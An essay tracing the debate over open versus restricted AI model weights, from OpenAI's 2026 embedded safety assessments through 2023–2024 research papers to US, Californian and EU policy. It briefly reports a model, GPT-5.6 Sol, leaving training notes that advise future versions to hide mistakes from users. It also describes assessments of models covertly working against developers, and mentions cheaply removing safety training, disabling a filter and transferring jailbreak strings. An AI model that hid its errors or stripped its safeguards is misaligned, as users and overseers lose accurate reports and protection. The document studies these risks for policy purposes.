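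Anthropic promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same with "employee-like access". Apollo Research welcomed the promises in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) but warned that they might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings. Apollo proposed that evaluators try to verify or refute the developer's specific safety claims, a method it adapted from auditing in other high-risk industries.

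### The November 2026 agreements

OpenAI announced the first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They were Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory that studies model behavior) and Goodfire (a company that analyzes models' internal workings). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, "based on what each evaluation needs". These could include source code, training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

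The terms differ a good deal among the four. Transluce published its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected terms for the others, and his *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes both OpenAI and Apollo.

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI provides | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months for a team of six, with selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, and monitoring records | Mowshowitz |
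| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, with few details | Mother Jones |
| METR | Bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) that the company's own tests may have missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Mowshowitz |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, some internal tests, and the reasoning that models write before answering | Transluce |

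Apollo can question checkpoints and read reinforcement learning records, including the rewards the model received, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This is more access than API customers get or testers of finished models usually got. Apollo can use the records to look for when a bad habit appeared. For example, OpenAI had already reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide mistakes from users.

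METR may set its own priorities, but only within the chosen run and the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, reports that METR had asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

Goodfire's arrangement is the least like an audit. The company writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work, but he was glad OpenAI was getting the help.

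### Who may talk to whom, and what they may publish

Critics objected most to the limits on contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. Apollo may talk only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

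A worried employee might reasonably decide not to bother. Von Arx said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Internal messages could do the same, since people write things to colleagues that they would never put in a report for an auditor. Companies have reasons to restrict access to these messages, which contain trade secrets and private matters. But Altman had offered access like an employee's, and an employee who had no Slack and could speak only to approved colleagues would struggle to do the job.

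The publication rules are less restrictive than the contact rules. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. The right is useful and close to what Casper and colleagues had asked for, but readers would know that evidence was missing without knowing how serious it was.

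Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it agreed not to publish results about internal-only models. This restriction matters more for Apollo's case, because internal use was one of Apollo's main reasons for wanting evaluators inside companies. A complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone besides management will read the findings. The committee can also hear disputes over access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and said its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

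The critics included three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed, who later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's offer an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz was more positive and said people should welcome credible partners doing valuable work while being clear that the program fell short of Altman's pledge.

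OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to the tools and models most important for assessing safety claims. ITPro also quotes OpenAI as saying the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary AI safety agreement it signed in September.

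EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo did not think it could do a credible assessment within OpenAI's limits on access. According to Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, OpenAI took the job to be only "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result at all. A pilot is a fair way to start something no company has done before, and a narrow assessment can still reliably answer a narrow question, but people may mistake it for an answer to a wider one.

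Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details. Transluce has said it will publish a record of what it asked for during the pilot and what OpenAI declined.

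## The case for making structured access the default, 2023–2024

Shevlane presented structured access in 2022 as an option that laboratories could choose. In 2023 other researchers proposed making it the normal way to release the most dangerous models, and some wanted governments to enforce this. Their opponents replied that nobody had shown how much harm publishing model weights added.

### Licences for dangerous models

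In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed rules for "frontier AI" in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They used the term for foundation models (models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks) that could be capable enough to severely threaten public safety, for instance by letting a non-expert make a new biological weapon. They did not think any existing model was that capable.

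They gave three reasons for regulating such models early. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and users may discover them only after release. Developers can't reliably stop people from getting around a model's safeguards. Capabilities spread quickly through publication, theft and imitation, and other groups commonly matched a new result within one or two years.

Under the proposal, governments would work with outside experts to set safety standards, and developers would have to report to regulators on the models they were building. Regulators could fine companies that broke the rules. Companies might need a licence to release the riskiest models and perhaps another to develop them, since someone could steal a model before its release. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing the models of 2023 could be an excessive burden.

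The standards would require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine it, and release it on terms that matched the risk. Anderljung and colleagues sketched four levels:

| Assessed risk to public safety | Example | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school questions about biology | Release it with no extra restrictions |
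| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads and summarizes scientific literature as well as a person, but has no new insights | Keep the weights from high-risk parties and watch for new dangers, perhaps for 12 months |
| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Release it with safeguards such as identity checks, limits on fine-tuning and close monitoring |
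| Severe risks that safeguards can't reduce enough | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Keep it from everyone, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

The third level amounts to compulsory structured access. Anderljung and colleagues thought it might be prudent to keep potentially dangerous models off the internet until developers could show that releasing them was safe. They compared this to an embargo on news of a software flaw. For other models, they believed publishing the weights could be an important public good.

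A regulator would also have to know which models to examine. One option was to cover every foundation model that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, probably more than any model had used by then. A developer knows this number before training begins, so the rule would be simple to apply. But algorithms improve, so a fixed limit would miss a growing number of capable models over time. Someone could also download a model trained with just under the limit and train it further. To prevent this, Anderljung and colleagues suggested minimal requirements for publishing models that had used a tenth or a hundredth as much computing. Some developers of open-weight models would then have faced rules because of what others might do with their work.

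### The threshold and the argument from irreversibility

In September 2023, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues dealt directly with published weights in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Three of them, including Anderljung, had also worked on the July paper. The group agreed that open source had done much more good than harm so far, but argued that this might change once models passed a certain level of ability.

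"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" called a model "highly capable" if it performed well on a broad range of mental tasks, often as well as a person or better. The paper warned that such a model might help someone cause serious physical harm or disrupt important functions of society. It avoided the word "frontier" because a model that can help build a weapon is still dangerous after better models have moved the frontier.

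Seger and colleagues thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could be too dangerous to publish, though they did not predict that it would be or claim that any existing model was. Part of their evidence came from Anthropic, whose tests with biosecurity experts had suggested that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor's work compared with the internet alone. Anthropic thought the effect was probably small in 2023 but could become a real risk in two to three years. The case for a threshold relied on precaution and early warning signs because nobody had yet observed harm on that scale.

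The argument from irreversibility is that a developer who withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but can't take them back after publishing them. Seger and colleagues added that people usually want updates to ordinary software because they make it work better, but a safety update to a model often removes a capability. Someone who uses an image generator to make nude art therefore has a reason to keep the old version, and a criminal has a stronger reason.

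Safeguards on published models are also easy to remove. Seger and colleagues reported that a user could disable Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting one line of code. They estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million training the largest Llama 2 model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of that model's chat version for less than $200.

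Publishing one model's weights can also make other models easier to attack. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to calculate strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Irreversibility is a good reason to wait when the developer is likely to learn something by waiting. But it doesn't settle how long to wait, and it applies equally to harmless models, so the argument needs a threshold to be useful. Waiting can also have lasting effects, because businesses and universities that spend several years building on closed services may find it hard to switch when open models arrive.

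### Other ways to get the benefits

Seger and colleagues examined three benefits of open source and asked whether developers could provide each of them at less risk.

Companies can fix simple bugs themselves, but it helps to have many outside investigators working on complex safety problems, and some of them need to fine-tune the model to find out what it can do. Seger and colleagues suggested that, instead of releasing the weights, developers could give access to auditors, hire outside testers and reward the public for reporting faults. OpenAI offered the public $20,000 in API credits for reporting faults in ChatGPT and received over 1,500 submissions, but few of them showed anything its own testers had missed.

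They also recommended staged release behind an API as a test. If the developer has to add many safeguards between stages, it learns that the model would be dangerous without them, and an attacker with the weights could run the model without them.

The next benefit Seger and colleagues considered was faster progress. They thought that open weights helped most with adapting models to new uses, and less with safety research, because many academics lacked the computers to run the largest models. They thought open weights did least to advance the most capable models, because training one cost $10 million to $100 million in computing alone. Developers could instead let outsiders write add-on programs for a closed model. Developers could also build research APIs, or send the weights to vetted partners with an identifying mark in each copy. An independent body could choose the researchers, so that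 companies didn't favor their friends.

The last benefit was spreading control over AI. Seger and colleagues distinguished between who develops AI, who uses it, who profits from it and who governs it. Publishing weights widens participation in development the most and in governance the least. A company that publishes a model still decides to do so alone, and it can build outsiders' improvements into its products. Their alternatives included citizens' assemblies, democratically chosen boards, and a "golden share" that could outvote all other shares, held by a trust under a committee representing the public.

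Some of the substitutes are much more convincing than others. Companies could have hired auditors within weeks, but public control of AI companies needed institutions that mostly didn't exist. Most of the substitutes also depend on the developer's cooperation, as the terms OpenAI set for its outside assessors in 2026 show, whereas someone with the weights needs no further permission. Seger and colleagues acknowledged that their alternatives had shortcomings and would not replace everything lost.

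### What the proposals asked of whom

Seger and colleagues ended with five recommendations:

1. Developers and governments should accept that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish, at least at first.
2. Developers should assess the risks before publishing such a model, including what others could do by fine-tuning it. Testers should therefore be able to fine-tune it before release.
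3. Developers should consider other ways to achieve what they want from publication.
4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should agree on when it is safe to release each part of a model, such as the weights or the training code.
5. Governments should enforce safety measures where the stakes are high enough, through liability, licences or fines.

Only the fifth recommendation would be binding, and Seger and colleagues didn't recommend a particular mix of laws. They warned that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors. The first recommendation includes the phrase "at least initially", which allows publication once society is better prepared or safeguards improve.

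In October 2023 the Partnership on AI published draft voluntary guidance for companies that release foundation models. Its recommendations were more demanding for more capable models and more open releases. The Partnership advised developers of the most advanced models to start with staged release and restricted access, and to consider publishing the weights once they were confident in their safeguards. This was close to what Seger and colleagues wanted, but without a regulator, so a company that ignored the guidance risked little more than criticism.

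### The marginal-risk reply

In February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that researchers should measure the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond existing tools. In their view, critics had often focused on whether people could misuse open models, which wasn't enough because people could also misuse closed models, search engines and textbooks.

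*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the six steps of their method. A made-up case, a gang that uses an open model to write emails that trick office workers into revealing passwords, shows how the steps would work:

1. Specify the threat. The researcher says who the gang is, whom it targets and how it uses the model.
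2. Assess the risk without open models. The gang could write the emails itself or pay someone to do it.
3. Assess the existing defences. Companies already have spam filters and ask for a second proof of identity at login.
4. Provide evidence of the marginal risk. The researcher might compare how many workers the gang deceives with and without the model.
5. Assess how hard the added risk is to defend against. Filters may cope with more emails of a familiar kind, but not with emails tailored to each worker.
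6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. The researcher might not know, for example, whether the gang would use a closed model instead.

A study showing that a model can write convincing emails covers the first step and perhaps part of the fourth. A researcher who studies spam filters might conclude that there is little to worry about, and both findings could be correct. Kapoor and colleagues thought the debate had been so contentious because earlier studies covered different steps and made different assumptions. They reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and biological weapons, and found that most of it didn't clearly assess marginal risk.

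Kapoor and colleagues said that the evidence was too weak to measure the marginal risk of open models, which does not show that the risk is low. They did consider it low in some cases where there was experience with older technology, such as automated searches for software flaws. They also expected the risk to change as models and defences improved, and for software flaws it did. By 2026 OpenAI was restricting its best model for finding such flaws to vetted customers.

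Kapoor and colleagues also described five benefits of open models and pointed out limits on some of them:

- More people can decide how a model should behave. The developer of a closed model makes that choice alone, for every user.
- Businesses can adapt a model with private data and improve it for neglected languages. However, developers of open models usually don't see how people use them, so they have less information for improving them.
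- Scientists can repeat experiments on the same model and do work that safety filters would block, such as simulating toxic conversations. For some questions, such as how a model acquires a bias, they also need the training data.
- Outsiders can examine a model more closely. Published weights don't reveal where the data came from, who did the labor or how people are using the model.
- Customers have more choice, and fewer products depend on the same model. A flaw in one widely used model could affect all of them, much as flaws in common computer chips once did.

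The list resembles that of Seger and colleagues, who also thought the benefits had limits. But Seger and colleagues asked whether another arrangement could provide the same benefits, while Kapoor and colleagues asked whether the harms were large enough to justify looking for one.

Marginal risk became a standard idea, but researchers have had trouble measuring it. Zhang notes that developers need a shared baseline for comparison, which is often hard to establish. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

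The amount of risk a release seems to add can also depend on the baseline. Zhang describes how OpenAI tested the larger version of gpt-oss on practical biology problems before publishing it in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models, and other open-weight models did about as well. gpt-oss therefore added little risk compared with those open-weight models, but it might have added a lot compared with the tools people had in 2023. The same problem had come up in the last step of GPT-2's release.

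### Who gains from a restriction

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published an open letter on 31 October 2023, the day before a British government summit on AI safety. Its signers, who included Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, accepted that people could misuse open models, but argued that people could misuse closed ones too and that public access and scrutiny made technology safer. They also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies and harm competition.

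This could happen in several ways. A large company can afford the lawyers and tests that a licence requires, but a university group often can't. Regulators who need technical advice tend to get it from the companies they regulate. A rule against publishing weights also protects companies that sell access to their models from having to compete with free ones.

Anderljung and colleagues had already named most of these dangers, as well as the danger that governments would abuse their power over AI. They suggested subsidies for smaller developers and powers to act against companies that abused their market position. But some of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and OpenAI put the paper on its website as *Frontier AI regulation* (2023). The other side had interests too, since the 25 people behind the marginal-risk paper included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla's AI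 company, all of which had promoted open models.

The argument about power is strongest against rules that reach small developers, such as requirements for models far below the computing threshold. It is weaker against a rule that covers only the few companies able to train the most advanced models, because that market is already concentrated. Even there, a company like Meta that gives its model away offers others an alternative to paying its competitors, and a rule that stopped it would remove that alternative.

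### Where the two sides disagreed

Seger and colleagues worried about models that might appear in a few years, while Kapoor and colleagues assessed the evidence on models that already existed. Open models could have added little measurable harm by 2023 even if a later one would add a great deal.

They also agreed on more than the public argument suggested. Anderljung and colleagues had written that a model's abilities should count as dangerous only if access to them significantly increases the risk of harm, which is the idea of marginal risk, though they didn't use the term. The groups had also talked to each other. Anderljung and colleagues thanked Bommasani for his comments, and Seger and colleagues thanked Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Peter Cihon of GitHub, both of whom later worked on the marginal-risk paper. That summer, Anderljung discussed the regulation paper with Irene Solaiman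 and Jeremy Howard of fast.ai in a webinar held by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

Anderljung et al. and Kapoor et al. disagreed mainly about what to do while evidence about a model's risks was missing. Under the rules Anderljung et al. sketched, a developer who couldn't settle whether its model was dangerous would face temporary restrictions. Kapoor et al. put more of the burden of proof on people who claimed that open models were dangerous.

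The available tests are a problem for both approaches. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state program develop weapons of mass destruction. A rule that requires proof of safety could therefore keep weights private indefinitely, while one that requires proof of harm could come into effect after the harmful model was already on thousands of computers.

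Capability thresholds are a partial answer because they specify in advance which test results will count. Many large developers now publish policies that set such thresholds. A company might restrict a model to verified users if it passes one threshold in a dangerous field, and not release it publicly at all if it passes a higher one. But the companies write these policies themselves, and Zhang reports that nobody knows whether companies would follow them under pressure. He also found no clear way for a government's concern about a model to lead to restrictions on its weights.

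Proposals also differ on what a threshold should measure. Seger and colleagues proposed an absolute threshold, so a dangerous model would not become acceptable merely because better ones existed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* instead recommends adjusting precautions to how a model compares with the best closed ones, with the strictest testing for open models that surpass them. The relative approach is more practical when a similar capability is already widely available, but a developer could then publish a dangerous model by waiting for its competitors to build a better one.

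In September 2026, Toh and Jain still defended a firm version of structured access as the default. They would allow open weights for teaching and some research, but would not let the public download models at or near the frontier. Regulators or independent bodies would decide which models belonged in each group, whereas Shevlane had left the first decision to developers.

Some of the people and companies behind the 2023 proposals later changed their emphasis. In May 2024, Anderljung and other researchers argued that society should also prepare for dangerous capabilities to spread, because restricting them would become harder over time. OpenAI argued for licensing on its website in July 2023, then published the weights of gpt-oss two years later.

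## How governments answered the proposals, 2023–2025

The proposals by Anderljung, Seger and their colleagues depended on governments making structured access compulsory for dangerous models. Officials in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels considered the idea between 2023 and 2025, some of them in detail, but none adopted a general requirement that developers keep model weights private.

| Measure | Would it have restricted published weights? | What became of it |
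|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley letter, June 2023 | No, the senators only asked questions | No legal force |
| US executive order, October 2023 | No, it ordered a study | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Gladstone report, March 2024 | Yes, for powerful models | Not adopted |
| NTIA report, July 2024 | No, but it kept the option open | Advisory |
| EU AI Act, in force from August 2024 | Not by default, though the most capable models carry extra duties | In force |
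| California's SB 1047, August 2024 | Only where a release posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| US diffusion rule, January 2025 | No, it exempted them | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No, it encouraged them | Federal policy |

### The senators' letter to Meta

On 6 June 2023, three months after LLaMA leaked, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. The senators, who led the Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, said Meta should have known that the model would spread and appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment (U.S. Senate, 2023).

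The senators agreed that open models help researchers find faults and keep a few companies from dominating the field. But they thought that, at this stage, developers could update and control centralized models more effectively. As an example, they said that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son who needs money, while LLaMA complied. The comparison was a little unfair, since ChatGPT was a finished product and LLaMA was a raw model for researchers that Meta had not trained to refuse, although the raw model was the one that had leaked.

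They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, and whether it had a policy on when a model should not be public. They also asked whether it had considered an API or a "more limited sandbox" on its own machines, which is close to what Shevlane had proposed.

Meta was free to ignore the suggestion in the Senate letter about the LLaMA leak. Experts quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* still saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI, because Congress was considering how to regulate the field. In July 2023, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 and allowed most companies to use them commercially.

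### The executive order and the NTIA report

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs, their safety tests and how they protected model weights. It also asked the Commerce Department to consult the public about models with published weights and report on the risks, the benefits and possible policies.

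In March 2024, while that study was under way, a report commissioned by the State Department made more drastic proposals. Gladstone AI, a small American company that advises on AI risk, recommended that the government urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for offenders. It also suggested that Congress consider banning training runs above a certain amount of computing. The report did not represent the department's views, and neither ban became law.

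The Commerce Department assigned its study to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy. NTIA received 332 comments and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The report lists structured access and compulsory staged release among the ways to restrict weights. NTIA recommended against any restriction "at this time" and proposed that the government monitor the risks.

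NTIA's main reason was that the evidence could not settle the question either way. It used a demanding version of marginal risk, the test that Kapoor and colleagues had promoted that February. To count, a risk had to be greater for open models than for closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technology. It also had to come from what future models would add to those already published, which nobody could recall. NTIA found that existing research rarely met all three conditions. It thought no current model, open or closed, gave more help with biological or chemical weapons than the internet did.

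NTIA also doubted that restrictions would address harms that were already happening. The executive order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, but people were using much smaller ones to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent. Size was also a poor guide to ability. Meta's Llama 3 8B was too small to meet the order's definition, but on several benchmarks it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B, which did meet it.

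Restrictions could also slow safety research, push investment to countries with looser rules, and cut off evidence that officials needed. Other countries could still publish similar models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights, as some courts had held for open-source software.

NTIA left open the possibility of acting later. It wanted the government to choose warning signs for each risk, set thresholds, and consider intervening when a model crossed one. Closed models would serve as an early warning, because open ones tended to catch up within months or years. NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway" and recommended that the government measure it. If a closed model became able to help a novice make a weapon, officials would have that long to decide whether to stop anyone from publishing an open equivalent.

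This plan is sensible if the government can act before open-weight models catch up. The European Commission proposed its AI law in April 2021, and the duties for general models began to apply in August 2025. If open-weight models were a year behind, they would catch up long before a new law took effect, so the option to restrict them later is much less useful unless Congress creates the power in advance. NTIA mentioned export control law as a possible source of authority but did not examine the legal question in detail. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks, and that evidence of danger might arrive only after someone had released a dangerous model.

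President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The recommendations had bound nobody.

### California's SB 1047

California State Senator Scott Wiener's bill came closer to restricting published weights than anything in Washington. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model that summer, with about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations, so the bill would not have covered it.

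Developers of covered models would have had to write a safety plan, test for dangerous abilities, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere would not have counted, so the bill included a form of marginal risk.

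Open developers objected most to the shutdown duty and to their responsibility for "derivatives", the copies and altered versions of a model. A developer can't switch off copies that others have downloaded. The June draft defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, stopping "a covered model", or stopping all derivatives under the developer's control, and only the last of these was clearly limited to copies the developer controlled. Legislative staff wrote in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that draft, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), that downloaded models would not contain a kill switch. Legislators later limited the duty to models "controlled by a developer".

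The derivatives problem was harder to fix by redrafting. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a covered model that refuses to help with hacking, and a criminal group spends $200,000 on fine-tuning to remove the refusals. The group would have no duties under the bill, because fine-tuning made someone a developer only if they spent more than $10 million and used a great deal of computing power. The company would have had to consider such changes in its tests before release and take reasonable care to build in safeguards against critical harm. If it sold access through an API instead, it could refuse the fine-tuning request or close the account. The bill applied the same standard to both kinds of release, but a company that published weights had fewer ways to meet it.

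The final wording of SB 1047 made the developer's responsibility less clear. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the cheap alterations that people worried about most. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, apparently written by supporters, describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version. Either way, the developer had to test how others might alter the model.

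Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) argued in a letter to Wiener that this asked too much, since the maker of a word processor can't guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They also objected that developers would have to give "reasonable assurance" that altered versions were safe, a term they found too vague.

The ransom note comparison is weak because a word processor adds almost nothing to a kidnapper's abilities, while the bill concerned models that might add a great deal to an attacker's. The three organizations made a stronger point about proof, since a developer cannot test every change that strangers might make to a model.

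Wiener made several concessions. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, he promised that developers would not be liable for models that others had substantially fine-tuned. In August legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, and removed the criminal penalties. They also reserved a seat for the open-source community on the board that would oversee the rules. Fines would apply only where a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat, and a first fine could not exceed 10% of the computing cost of training.

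These changes did not satisfy the critics. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) asked the governor to consider the serious harm the bill might do to open source. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, about an earlier draft, conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model but called it "a gradual legislated phasing out". Start-ups feared that Meta would stop publishing its models to avoid liability. House Science Committee Democrats wrote to the speaker of the Assembly that the bill focused on speculative misuse and could entrench dominant companies.

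A company could benefit from keeping its model weights private and still not want the state to supervise it. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google and OpenAI, which kept their best models private, among the bill's opponents along with Meta, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. OpenAI had argued for licensing the year before.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, even though smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting, and that rules should rest on empirical evidence. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

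Newsom did not mention open weights. His objection to the size threshold does not help open developers much, because the threshold kept universities and small companies out of the bill. A law covering small but dangerous models would reach many more of them. A year later he signed a narrower law by Wiener, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Unlike the earlier bill, it does not ban unreasonably risky releases.

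### The EU's exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets lighter rules for some developers that publish their models' weights. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. The Act waives these duties if the developer releases the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publishes the weights and a description of the model's design and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

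The exemption makes sense because someone who can download and examine a model has less need of the developer's documentation. It applies only to models with open licences, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that limit commercial use or set conditions based on a company's number of users. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with over 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so it probably doesn't qualify.

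The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", meaning those with some of the most advanced abilities, which could cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes systemic risk in any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train, though a developer may contest this. The threshold is a tenth of California's, and Llama 3.1 405B is above it. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

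Publishing the weights can replace a technical manual, but it doesn't show what a model can do if misused, and it makes some risks harder to reduce. The preamble to the EU AI Act says that a model's potential for misuse depends partly on how the developer releases it and whether users can remove its safeguards. It adds that early notice to the Commission is especially valuable for open models because the rules may be harder to enforce after release.

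The Act therefore doesn't ban anyone from publishing a highly capable model, but a developer that does so has to show that it has dealt with the risks despite losing control of the copies. The Commission can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and fine one that refuses, but it could not use these powers over such models until August 2026. Withdrawing a model would also achieve much less if its weights had been published than if it were available only through an API. Like SB 1047, the Act gives the developer of a dangerous model a legal reason to prefer structured access without requiring it.

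### The American diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on the export of AI chips and model weights. The chip controls got most of the attention, but the rule also created the first American export controls on weights. Companies would have 120 days after official publication to comply, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025).

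King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains that the Commerce Department's rule set a worldwide licensing requirement for closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It also covered models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. A company could still serve foreign customers through an API on American servers, so the rule mainly controlled where the model weights could go. In effect, it used export law to reinforce structured access, but only for developers that had already chosen that approach.

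Published weights were exempt from the controls, as published information generally is under American export law. A company could therefore put a model online for everyone, including people in China, without the licence it might need to copy an equally capable controlled model to a data centre abroad. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that the exemption left most open-source development outside the controls.

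The officials who wrote the AI Diffusion rule exempted open weights because they judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. The most advanced models were also closed, so controls on closed weights covered the abilities a rival would most want to steal. This justification weakens as open models catch up with closed ones. From the New World's *The Case for Undoing Biden's AI Diffusion* opposed the rule but supported the exemption, because poorer countries need cheap models that they can adapt.

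The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. It objected mostly to the burden on American companies and the limits on selling chips to friendly countries, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of whether officials thought weights needed protection. As Harvard Law Review notes, the withdrawal did remove the export control category that would have covered weights.

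### The 2025 AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight models. It gives familiar reasons, such as avoiding dependence on a single supplier, letting organizations use models with private data, and supporting academic research. The plan adds that open models could become global standards, so the United States should want the leading ones to be American.

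The plan leaves the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer". It proposes better access to computing for start-ups and academics, and asks NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. A year earlier, NTIA had proposed monitoring those models for signs of danger. The plan keeps some of the monitoring by asking a federal centre to evaluate the most advanced systems for national security risks, but it does not tie any limits on publication to the results.

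### Why structured access stayed voluntary

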